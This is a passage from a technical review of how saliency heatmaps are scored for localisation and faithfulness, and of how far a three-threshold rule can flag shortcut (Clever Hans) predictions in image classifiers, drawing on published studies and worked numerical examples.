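At a threshold of 0.3, the average heatmap passes with a black reference and fails with a white one, even though the classifier is the same. The method multiplies each pixel's gradients by how far the pixel differs from the reference, so a black pixel gets no importance when the reference is black. This matters a great deal in the study's recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where a region of unusually low values can be the sign of disease. For those recordings, the share inside the annotation ranged from 0.08 to 0.28 depending on the reference.

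It can be hard to tell which of these explanations applies. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort brain scans into three tumour types. It classified 94.87% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the tumour in only 7.13% of these scans, and only 3.21% of the heatmap's importance lay within the tumour.

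The classifier could plausibly be using a shortcut, because earlier research predicted the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy and the choice of slice. But Grad-CAM's grid has only about 12 cells along each side of these scans, and a small tumour may fill one or two of them. The 3.21% share is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the scan the tumour covers. Akter and colleagues conclude only that accuracy and localisation are different things, which seems right.

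### Shortcuts inside the outline

A heatmap on the object does not prove that the classifier used the right evidence either. The classifier may have relied on the logo on a lorry or the size of an ovarian follicle, which every localisation score counts as part of the object.

Bounding boxes make the problem worse because they include background. The box around a rider usually contains part of the horse. If a network outputs "person" because of the horse, the peak of the heatmap may fall on the horse's neck, inside the rider's box, and count as a hit in the pointing game. With a segmentation mask of the rider, the same heatmap would count as a miss. The PASCAL examples in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, in which the peak fell on a horse or motorbike, are therefore probably easier to detect, because the cue extended far enough outside the person's box.

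Classifiers can also use the right object in a limited way, which a localisation score would not reveal. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for sheep was only 0.25, because it relied on the wool rather than the shape of the animal, which the network used. This isn't a shortcut, because wool is part of a sheep, but the classifier would presumably have trouble with a shorn sheep or a woollen rug.

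Training can improve localisation directly. Akter and colleagues retrained their network with an added penalty that encouraged the heatmap of a flipped or cropped scan to match the original heatmap, flipped or cropped in the same way. Across the three tumour types, the pointing game score rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of importance on the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of three faithfulness tests, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. Training a classifier this way would probably reduce the number of flags from the three-score rule, without good evidence that the classifier relied more on the tumour.

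### Simulations in which the evidence is known

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, object that grading heatmaps by localisation confuses the correctness of the explanation with that of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrated the same objection with a car on a road.

To separate the two, the researchers made artificial pictures and controlled what the network learned from them. Each picture is 64 pixels square, with up to three white objects placed at random on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large square and a small square. They labelled the pictures according to a rule and trained a small network on them. They then tested it on new pictures showing every combination of objects. Many combinations differ in only one object, so this test shows which objects affect the network's answer.

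They used seven rules. Two were simple and depended on a single object, such as "output 1 if the large square is present". The other five combined several objects. In one of these, if the small square is present, the answer depends on whether the large square is too. Otherwise, it depends on the letter.

For each rule, the researchers computed the share of importance on the objects that determined the answer, and counted a heatmap as successful if this share exceeded 0.5. Under the simple rules, most of the ten explanation methods succeeded on average. But the share fell when the picture contained more objects, even though the network still used only one of them. This implies that the localisation score in the three-score rule will be low for crowded scenes even when the network uses the right object.

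Under the complex rules the methods did much worse. Only a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every type of picture for any complex rule, and it did so for just one of the five. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so a person could not have worked out from its heatmaps what the network was using. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below 0.5, even for the simple rules.

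The pictures are very artificial, though two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, gave similar results. The simulations are a problem for the three-score rule because using it to judge a model requires assuming that the heatmap is accurate. The better methods can help with a classifier that always relies on one cue, which resembles the simple rules, but they mostly failed on the complex rules, which are closer to a classifier that uses a source tag only when the horse is partly hidden.

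### Heatmaps that ignore the classifier

A localisation score also needs a comparison with chance, because a heatmap unrelated to the classifier will sometimes land on the object. Kuturin and colleagues used three such heatmaps as controls: random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture, and a map of the edges of things in the picture. On 200 edited photographs, the heatmap's peak fell inside the edited region 7.5% of the time for random noise, 56% for the centre blob and 65% for the edge map. No explanation method that gave a usable heatmap for all 200 pictures beat the edge map.

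On the smallest edits, the researchers' own method overlapped the edited region better than the centre blob did, but on the eight largest the blob was clearly better. A large region nearly always includes the centre of the picture.

They also found the opposite combination. For one method, blurring the highlighted areas changed the classifier's output more than blurring random areas did, yet its heatmaps overlapped the edited region slightly less than random ones. The classifier labelled only 75 of the 200 pictures as AI-generated and may not have been using the edited region in the rest, which could explain the low overlap. A heatmap can evidently contain information about a classifier and still miss the annotated region.

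### Overlap and reliance in heart ultrasound

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared overlap and reliance on the same cases. Its models estimate a number from an ultrasound video rather than classifying an image. The number is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each video, where it was fullest and where it was emptiest.

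The researchers tested two networks on videos of adults, the convolutional network R(2+1)D and the transformer VideoMAE, which processes a video as a set of patches. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D and with a method based on attention and gradients for VideoMAE. Both methods produce a 7 by 7 grid for each part of the video, and the top 30% of cells formed the highlighted region. The overlap is the fraction of this region that lies on the ventricle, so it is closely related to IoSR.

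The comparison had four steps.

1. Score random heatmaps in exactly the same way to find the chance level. It was 0.164 for adults. People usually take the ventricle's share of the picture as the chance level, but real heatmaps have a structure of their own, and the two numbers differ.

2. Replace the ventricle in every frame with pixels drawn at random from other parts of the ultrasound image. This keeps a natural range of brightness but destroys the structure. A black patch could have acted as a signal itself.

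3. Do the same to an equally large control region elsewhere, and subtract its effect from that of the ventricle:

$$u = |EF_{\text{abl}} - EF_0| - |EF_{\text{ctl}} - EF_0|$$

4. Replace the part of the highlighted region that lies outside the ventricle, in case the network was using something the experts had not traced.

In the formula, $EF_0$ is the original estimate, $EF_{\text{abl}}$ the estimate without the ventricle and $EF_{\text{ctl}}$ the estimate without the control region. If an estimate of 60% falls to 48% without the ventricle and to 58% without the control region, $u$ is 12 − 2 = 10 points. Removing the ventricle then changes the estimate 12/2 = 6 times as much as removing the control region.

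Han and Kim repeated the work with R(2+1)D on videos of children.

| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| AUC of overlap for predicting reliance on the ventricle | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

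On adults, overlap ranked the two networks correctly but made them look similar. They differed by 18% in overlap but threefold in reliance. The 18% is uncertain because the two networks had different explanation methods, and three copies of VideoMAE that differed only in random seed varied by 5.7%.

The AUC is more relevant to a rule applied to single predictions. For VideoMAE it was 0.52, so the overlap on a video gave almost no indication of whether the network needed the ventricle for that video. For R(2+1)D it was 0.67, which is useful but far from reliable. Noise in the replacements is unlikely to explain these low AUCs, because two independent batches of replacements agreed well (reliability 0.90 to 0.98). In the 62% of VideoMAE cases where neither replacement mattered, the heatmaps still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times the chance level.

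Overlap also rated R(2+1)D higher on children than on adults, although the network relied less on the ventricle in children. Part of this may come from the study's correction for chance, which divides the overlap by the chance level. The ventricle takes up less of the picture in children, so their chance level was lower, at 0.124, and dividing by a smaller number allows a higher score. Before that division, the overlaps were about 0.69 for adults and 0.58 for children. Another common correction subtracts chance and divides by the largest possible improvement, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). It gives about 0.63 for adults and 0.53 for children, which ranks the two groups the same way as the reliance figures. Anyone who sets a localisation threshold for objects of different sizes would also have to choose between these corrections.

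The measured reliance also depended on how many frames were altered. Han and Kim first replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the experts had traced. This changed VideoMAE's estimate by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0182 for the control region, and in 95% of cases neither replacement mattered. These results suggested that the network did not use the ventricle at all. But when they replaced it in all 32 frames, the ventricle had twice the effect of the control. Evidently, the other 30 frames had given the network enough information to make its estimate. A photograph can contain similar redundancy, as in the example of the source tag and the hurdle.

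The replacement is also limited, because a network that relied only on the position of the dark area, and not on its structure, would appear not to use the ventricle.

Han and Kim tested whether high overlap indicates reliance on the annotated region, while the three-score rule depends on whether low overlap indicates reliance on something else. The group closest to the rule's target is the one in which the highlighted region outside the ventricle mattered and the ventricle did not. It contained 20 of 600 cases for VideoMAE (3.3%) and 60 of 1,255 for R(2+1)D on adults (4.8%). Han and Kim treat these as cases where the experts' outline may be incomplete. In photographs with a good outline of the object, similar cases would be candidates for Clever Hans predictions. If Clever Hans predictions are this rare, even a moderate false alarm rate would make most flagged predictions false alarms.

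### What the other two conditions can remove

The rule never uses localisation alone, which answers some of the objections to it. The table is based on the assumption that the faithfulness test works as intended.

| Source of error | Effect of the confidence condition | Effect of the faithfulness condition |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap does not reflect what the classifier used | Little | Can remove the false alarm |
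| The classifier used context that the task allows | None | None, because the context really affects the output |
| The outline leaves out part of the object | None | None, because the missing part really affects the output |
| A coarse heatmap spills over the object's edge | None | Little, because the highlighted region still contains the object |
| The shortcut lies inside the outline | Cannot recover the missed case | Cannot recover the missed case |

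The faithfulness condition matters most, but it helps with only one of the five errors. When the error comes from context or an incomplete outline, a more faithful heatmap makes a false alarm more likely, because it will meet both conditions by being faithful and falling outside the outline.

The last row follows from the rule's requirement that a picture meet all three conditions. Adding a condition can remove pictures from the list but cannot add any, so a picture whose heatmap falls on the object stays off the list whatever its confidence and faithfulness scores.

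Some of these errors can be reduced by using masks instead of boxes, which include background, and by correcting for chance, which makes small and large objects more comparable. For the rest, a tester could edit the highlighted region of each flagged picture and, in a separate test, replace the object, as Han and Kim replaced the ventricle. If only the edit outside the object changes the prediction, a person still has to decide whether that region is a shortcut, permitted context or a part of the object that the annotator left out. If only replacing the object changes the prediction, the flag was probably a false alarm. If neither edit changes it, the classifier may have used something else, or the rest of the picture may contain enough evidence to support the prediction after either edit.

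## Does a high faithfulness score show that the heatmap can be trusted?

When a heatmap misses the object, either the classifier used something other than the object or the heatmap misrepresents what the classifier used. The three-score rule relies on the faithfulness score to exclude the second possibility. If an inaccurate heatmap can pass the faithfulness test, the rule will flag shortcuts that don't exist. It will also miss real shortcuts if an accurate heatmap can fail the test.

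Bad heatmaps are common enough for this to matter. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained networks to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, so they knew which pixels determined the correct answer. They tested sixteen explanation methods, and popular ones often did no better than random heatmaps or a filter that marks edges.

Some of the misplaced importance fell on background pixels that contain no information about the class but can help a network in other ways, for example by indicating the brightness of the lighting. Clark and colleagues count importance on such pixels as an error. A faithfulness test might not remove this importance, because the output may depend on those pixels, and the rule could then flag a network for correcting for the lighting.

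### Insertion, deletion and retraining

The insertion test, which the rule uses, restores a blurred picture in the order of the heatmap. The deletion test goes the other way. It starts from the complete picture, removes the most important pixels first, and records how fast the output falls. If $J_0$ is the complete picture and $J_k$ the picture after $k$ removals, a common deletion score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

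$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f_c(J_0) - f_c(J_k)\big)$$

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They replaced the pixels ranked highest in the heatmaps with an average colour in every training and test picture, trained networks from scratch on the altered pictures, and measured their accuracy. If the heatmaps had found the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply.

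| Test | Sign of a good heatmap | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The output rises early | The network responds sensibly to a mostly blurred picture |
| Deletion | The output falls early | The network responds sensibly to a picture with holes, and the remaining pixels cannot replace the removed ones |
| Retraining | New networks lose accuracy | The new networks use the same evidence as the old one, and the holes do not reveal the class |

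Insertion and deletion tests can give opposite results for the same heatmap. The classifier in the earlier example outputs "horse" with a confidence of 0.95 if the image contains a source tag or a hurdle, and 0.10 if it contains neither. Suppose the heatmap ranks the tag first and the hurdle last. In the insertion test, the confidence rises to 0.95 as soon as the tag is restored, which is the best possible result. In the deletion test, it stays at 0.95 until the hurdle is removed at the end, which is the worst possible result.

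Both results are correct, since the tag is enough for the prediction but not necessary for it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that measures of these two properties can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and attributes this to a choice that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. Insertion seems the better choice for finding shortcuts, because a tag that is enough to produce "horse" is dangerous even if the classifier can also predict "horse" without it.

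Retraining cannot supply the rule's faithfulness score, because it grades an explanation method over a whole dataset and the rule needs a score for each picture. It also has a flaw, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a simple task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. Good heatmaps highlight the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained network can infer the side from the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmaps get a bad score. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, report a related leak on data built from logical formulas, where every explanation method they analysed encoded some information about the class in its scores.

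Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, fills the holes so that their shape is hard to detect, and it needs no retraining. But it still gives better scores to heatmaps that highlight compact regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before testing them. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. On bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when half of the picture was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28.2% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, though neither choice of pixels depends on the network. The insertion test may have a similar bias, which would help explain why the smooth heatmaps of Grad-CAM and RISE score best on iAUC.

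### Pictures unlike anything in the training data

Halfway through an insertion test, the input is a blurred image with sharp patches, unlike any image the network was trained on. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* gives an example using a photograph of an aeroplane. Near the end of the sequence, the output for "aeroplane" rises from close to 0 to nearly 1 over two images, although only a few more pixels have been restored. Those pixels can hardly have contained all the evidence. More likely, the network could not recognise the aeroplane in the earlier images because they did not look enough like photographs.

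This makes iAUC too low. If the output stays near 0 for the first 80% of the steps and then jumps to nearly 1, iAUC is about 0.2, even if the heatmap ranked the pixels correctly. The rule would discard the picture, along with any shortcut in it.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with grey, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it because such pictures were unfamiliar. A steep fall in a deletion test is weak evidence that the removed pixels mattered, unless removing other pixels does much less harm. (Scattered grey pixels are an extreme case, and blurring is probably gentler.) *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a 2026 paper on a new explanation method, treats insertion and deletion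 scores as imperfect for this reason but still reports them.

Unfamiliar pictures can also give a bad heatmap a high faithfulness score. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for heatmaps with the highest possible insertion scores. These maps were fragmented and noisy but scored higher than all the others. The researchers then checked whether the maps reflected the original prediction.

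1. Run the network on the original picture and find the feature channel whose removal lowers the confidence most. Switch it off.

2. Repeat until the confidence has fallen below half its original value. The channels now switched off are the ones that supported the prediction.

3. Run the insertion test again with these channels still off, and divide the new score by the old one.

If the heatmap shows what the network used, most of the score should disappear. For the optimised heatmaps on convolutional networks, 79% to 82% of the score remained. The network was assigning the partly restored pictures to the right class through parts that had mattered little for the original photograph. The researchers also used the same kind of search to get confident predictions from completely black pictures.

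The danger is smaller for the rule as its inventors used it, because Grad-CAM doesn't search for a high insertion score. But a user who computes heatmaps with seven methods and keeps the one with the highest iAUC for each picture is doing a mild version of the same search.

### Blur, grey or noise

The tester also has to decide what a removed pixel should look like. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four ways of removing parts of breast MRI scans. One of them, attention masking, stops their transformer network from using a patch of the scan at all. The table gives the average area under the deletion curve for some of their heatmaps, where lower is better.

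| Heatmap | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scores only 0.008 better than a random heatmap, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's margin over random is 0.176. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans and probably disrupted the network wherever they appeared.

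A fixed threshold would be unreliable. If every average below 0.36 counted as a pass, random heatmaps would pass with black patches, while HiResCAM would fail with any other fill. The test set had only 116 scans, and the network classified only 57% of them correctly, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other networks. Attention masking also cannot be used on a convolutional network such as ResNet50.

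Replacing pixels with another colour doesn't always remove the feature they show. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that if every pixel along an edge takes the dataset's average colour, the edge remains, with a different contrast. Random colours destroy it more thoroughly. In their deletion tests, two explanation methods tied when pixels were replaced with the average colour but scored differently when random colours were used.

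Blurring leaves cues such as a blue sky in place. Starting from a plain grey image would remove them but bring back the sharp edges that blurring was meant to avoid. Han and Kim instead used replacement pixels from other parts of the same ultrasound image, which is a reasonable compromise where the surroundings don't contain the cue.

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* recommends repeating faithfulness tests with several fills for the removed pixels. The paper ranks twelve kinds of heatmap using black, white and two kinds of random fill. When the test removed single pixels, the agreement between the rankings from two fills was sometimes below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When it removed square patches, the agreement was always above 0.85. Removing patches therefore seems safer, but a stable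 ranking can still be wrong. With a ResNet-50, the patch test gave random heatmaps a good rank.

### Measures that disagree

Tests that all measure faithfulness should broadly agree. Tomsett and colleagues checked this in 2019 with methods that psychologists use to judge whether a questionnaire is reliable. They used a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and compared four explanation methods and an edge filter. They measured faithfulness in three ways: deleting the most important pixels first, deleting the least important first, and correlating each pixel's importance with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

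The two deletion orders gave roughly opposite rankings of the methods. The edge filter, which ignores the network, was among the best when the least important pixels were deleted first. The measures were also inconsistent from picture to picture. The highest agreement between pictures was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge filter, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means that every picture gives the same ranking of methods. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

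Removing the pixels that a good heatmap marks as most important should lower the output a lot, and removing the least important should lower it only a little. If the quality of the heatmap drove both results, the two falls should be negatively correlated. In the study, they were positively correlated for all five kinds of heatmap, from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution to the output. The most likely reason is that the classifier's confidence falls easily on some pictures whichever pixels are removed, so the deletion score would depend partly on the picture.

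Other results fit this reading. When the most important pixels were removed first, a picture that scored well with one explanation method tended to score well with the others (average correlations were 0.47 to 0.67). Pictures of frogs generally scored better than other classes. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adopts two of the reliability tests, treats such agreement between methods as a strength in a measure. That makes sense when choosing between explanation methods, since every method is tested on the same pictures. The three-score rule, however, applies one threshold to all pictures, so some will pass or fail for reasons unrelated to their heatmaps.

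Shanklin and colleagues define two measures as equivalent if both rank the explanations of a given prediction in the same order, even if one of them stretches or shifts the scores by a different amount for every picture. A measure can therefore be good for comparing heatmaps of the same photograph but useless for comparing heatmaps of different photographs, which the rule requires.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they present their results as an example of what can go wrong. Stassin and colleagues also found problems in a larger comparison, which used 2,000 pictures from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. They included three dummy heatmaps: random values, an edge filter and a blob in the centre. None of the faithfulness measures consistently ranked all three near the bottom.

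### How confidence gets into the score

Some of the dependence on the picture follows from the formula for iAUC. Let $T = f_c(I_N) - f_c(I_0)$ be the total rise in the output from the blurred picture to the complete one, and let $r_k$ be the share of this rise that the output has reached after step $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{f_c(I_k) - f_c(I_0)}{T}$$

Each term in the sum for iAUC is then $T \times r_k$, and $T$ is the same in all of them, so

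$$\mathrm{iAUC} = T \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k$$

The average of the $r_k$ describes how early the output rises, which can depend on the order of the pixels. $T$ is the confidence minus the output on the blurred picture, so it does not depend on the heatmap. If two heatmaps are equally good and the outputs on their blurred pictures are the same, the heatmap for the more confident prediction gets the higher iAUC. Dividing iAUC by $T$ removes this effect.

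The table compares the two versions on four invented pictures, each restored in quarters. The top row shows the boat from the earlier worked example.

| Picture | Confidence | Output on blurred picture | iAUC | iAUC divided by $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Same curve, weaker prediction | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Output rises in four equal steps | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
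| Class already visible in the blur | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

Each quarter of the third picture adds the same amount to the output, so there is no evidence that the heatmap found the important pixels. The picture still passes a threshold of 0.5 because its confidence is high. In the last picture, almost all of the rise in output comes in the first step, but the picture fails that threshold. A threshold of 0.7 on the divided score would reverse both results.

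The number of steps also matters. If the output rises in equal steps, the average of the $r_k$ is $(N+1)/(2N)$, which is 0.625 for four steps and 0.505 for a hundred. With a hundred steps, the third picture's iAUC would drop to about 0.45 and the picture would fail.

The confidence condition already removes pictures like the one in the second row. Among predictions with a confidence above 0.9, $T$ varies mainly because the starting outputs for the blurred pictures differ. The overlap between the two conditions therefore does less harm than one might expect from the formula.

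*Saliency-R1* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, uses a similar correction. It scales the model's output so that the output for a blank image is 0 and the output for the original is 1.

The correction is unreliable when $T$ is small. Suppose the output is 0.90 on the blurred picture, 0.96 on a half-restored one and 0.92 on the complete one. Then $T$ is 0.02, and the half-restored picture contributes 0.06/0.02 = 3 to an average that should not exceed 1. Even without such extreme values, the heatmap would explain only the last 0.02 of an output that was already 0.90 on the blurred picture. A user could require a minimum $T$ and set aside the pictures that fall below it, since the classifier may be relying on colour or layout alone for these.

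Another solution is to compare each heatmap with, say, 100 random heatmaps on the same picture and count how many score lower. The confidence and the output on the blurred picture affect all 101 scores equally, so they cannot change the ranking. Given Song and colleagues' results, the random heatmaps should be as smooth as the real one, which might otherwise score higher just because it is compact. The drawback is that every flagged picture would need about a hundred times as many runs of the network.

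### Faithful heatmaps of a bad reason

Even a perfect faithfulness test would not show whether the classifier's evidence was appropriate. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, because they planted the shortcuts and then measured the network's behaviour and its heatmaps separately.

The researchers pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images, onto photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained networks to classify the item. They made three versions of the dataset with a cue to the class, which was either a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A clean version had no such cue. Each version had 20,000 training images. The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned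 a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet.

The researchers also tried four methods of correcting the networks during training, as well as a combination of all four. Two methods act on the heatmap. One penalises importance outside the object, and the other rewards a heatmap that matches the object's outline. The other two change the pictures. One adds views that show only the object on a plain background, and the other teaches the network to be unsure when the object is missing.

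They evaluated the results on four axes.

- **Accuracy without the shortcut.** The cue appears at random in the test pictures, so it no longer helps.
- **Reliance.** The network sees the object alone, and then the shortcut alone. Subtracting the shortcut-only accuracy from the foreground-only accuracy shows which kind of evidence the network handles better. If it gets 60% right from objects alone and 90% from squares alone, the difference is −30 points.
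- **Localisation.** This is the share of the heatmap's importance that lies on the object.
- **Faithfulness.** The test removes pixels in both orders and checks whether the predicted class survives.

The uncorrected ResNet18 learned the shortcuts. As the cue became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same cue and fell on pictures with a random cue. When the cue was a coloured square, the network was more accurate on the square alone than on the object alone at all three strengths.

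Training on heatmaps raised the share of importance on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Adding object-only views raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the model rely more on the object, but had a smaller effect on the heatmaps. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each correction by its accuracy on pictures with a random cue. The object-only views worked best against the square and strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when the object is cut out, and less well against the tint, which also covers the object. Results for the transformer were broadly similar, though it had less room for improvement.

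The faithfulness test shows why a heatmap of a shortcut can score well. Dembinsky and colleagues used the decaying degradation score:

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(L_k - M_k), \qquad w_k = \Big(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$M_k$ is 1 if the network still outputs its original class after $k$ steps of removing the most important pixels first, and 0 otherwise. $L_k$ is defined the same way, but with the least important pixels removed first. The weight $w_k$ shrinks with every step, so early steps count most.

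Suppose a network outputs "shirt" only because of the coloured square, and the test has four steps. If a heatmap ranks the square highest, the network stops predicting "shirt" at once when the highest-ranked regions are removed first ($M$ = 0, 0, 0, 0), and only at the last step when the lowest-ranked are removed first ($L$ = 1, 1, 1, 0). The heatmap's score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.125 ≈ 1.55, the highest possible here. A heatmap that ranks the shirt highest and the square lowest looks sensible but scores −1.55, because it is wrong about what the network uses.

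This supports the logic of the three-score rule. If a network relies on the square, an accurate heatmap will miss the object but pass the faithfulness test, which is the combination the rule flags. Dembinsky and colleagues found that heatmaps from uncorrected networks could be highly faithful because they pointed at the square.

It also means that a better classifier does not necessarily have more faithful heatmaps. In one experiment, the background matched the class in 95% of the ResNet18's training pictures. Adding object-only views made the model more accurate and more reliant on the object, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods tested. Anyone judging the correction by average faithfulness would have concluded that it did harm.

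### When training has already improved the heatmaps

The localisation condition can fail if developers have trained a network on its heatmaps. Suppose a network relies on the square, and 25% of a heatmap's importance is on the object. With a localisation threshold of 0.3, the picture meets the condition for a flag. If training raises the share by 14 points, to 39%, the picture is no longer flagged, although the network may rely on the square nearly as much as before. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it directly. A network can probably reduce the training penalty by changing how its output responds to tiny changes in pixels, which these heatmaps measured, without changing which cue decides the class.

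The faithfulness score does not reliably reveal that the network still uses the square when the heatmap now points at the object. When the researchers combined all four corrections against the most reliable square, the network relied more on the object and the heatmaps moved onto it, but faithfulness dropped, apparently because the heatmaps had changed more than the network's behaviour. In other cases, training on heatmaps raised the faithfulness score as well. Even a low score would not help the rule catch the problem, because the rule flags only pictures with high faithfulness and low localisation.

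Anyone using the rule therefore needs to know how the network was trained. The gains in localisation were largest for heatmaps based on gradients, like those used in training, and smaller and less consistent for methods that cover parts of the picture, such as occlusion. If the developers penalised gradient heatmaps during training, occlusion would be the better choice for the rule. Measuring accuracy on objects alone and on suspected shortcuts alone would be better still because it doesn't involve a heatmap, but it can only test shortcuts that someone already suspects.

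## How threshold choices trade missed cases against false alarms

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* gives no values for the three thresholds, so users of the rule have to choose their own. Strict thresholds miss many Clever Hans predictions. Loosening them catches more, but most of the flagged predictions may then be sound. The best compromise depends on how common Clever Hans predictions are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

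### Tightening only removes flags

Tightening the rule means raising the confidence threshold $\theta_c$, lowering the localisation threshold $\theta_l$ or raising the faithfulness threshold $\theta_f$. Let $\theta'_c \ge \theta_c$, $\theta'_l \le \theta_l$ and $\theta'_f \ge \theta_f$ be the tighter values. If the tighter rule flags an image $I$, then

$$f_c(I) > \theta'_c \ge \theta_c, \qquad M_{loc}(I) < \theta'_l \le \theta_l, \qquad M_{faith}(I) > \theta'_f \ge \theta_f$$

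and so the looser rule flags it too. The tighter rule's list is therefore a subset of the looser rule's list. It can't contain more Clever Hans predictions or more sound ones, so missed cases cannot fall and false alarms cannot rise.

The proof holds for any explanation method, but only while the scores stay fixed. In the boat example, raising the cut-off for the salient region from 0.5 to 0.65 lowered IoSR from 0.2 to 0. Such a change can add or remove flags.

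Tightening a threshold can raise or lower precision. Suppose 60 of 90 flagged predictions are Clever Hans predictions, a precision of 67%, and tightening removes 30 of the 90. If 10 of those 30 were Clever Hans predictions, precision rises to 50/60, or 83%. If 25 were, it falls to 35/60, or 58%. Precision rises whenever Clever Hans predictions make up a smaller share of the removed predictions than of all those originally flagged.

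The subset argument also does not cover tightening one threshold while loosening another. This change may reduce both missed cases and false alarms, or increase both, so it makes sense to choose the three thresholds together.

### What each threshold loses

A high $\theta_c$ excludes Clever Hans predictions made with moderate confidence. If half of a source tag is cropped away and the output for "horse" is 0.6, a threshold of 0.9 excludes the image. Yet in a classifier that scores each class separately, 0.6 may well be enough to predict a horse.

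With a low $\theta_l$, the method misses shortcuts that lie close to the object. Suppose a network predicts "person" because of a horse, and three of the ten salient cells fall inside the rider's bounding box. The IoSR is 0.3, which meets the condition at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.2.

A high $\theta_f$ filters out predictions that rely on diffuse cues, such as a tint over the whole image. No small set of pixels restores such a prediction, so the output may rise evenly during the insertion test, which keeps iAUC low.

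These losses fall more heavily on some kinds of shortcut than on others. A strict $\theta_f$ could remove every prediction that relies on a tint and still leave overall recall fairly high, because source tags are more common. Anyone who measures recall should therefore report it separately for each kind of shortcut.

The pointing game scores each image as either 0 or 1, so changing $\theta_l$ between those values has no effect. A user can instead widen the margin around the object's outline, which turns some misses into hits and so works like a lower threshold.

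### Error rates of joined conditions

The table gives an invented recall and false alarm rate for each condition. The last column is recall divided by the false alarm rate.

| Condition | Clever Hans predictions that meet it | Sound predictions that meet it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Low localisation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| High faithfulness | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
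| All three, if independent | 0.576 | 0.06 | 9.6 |

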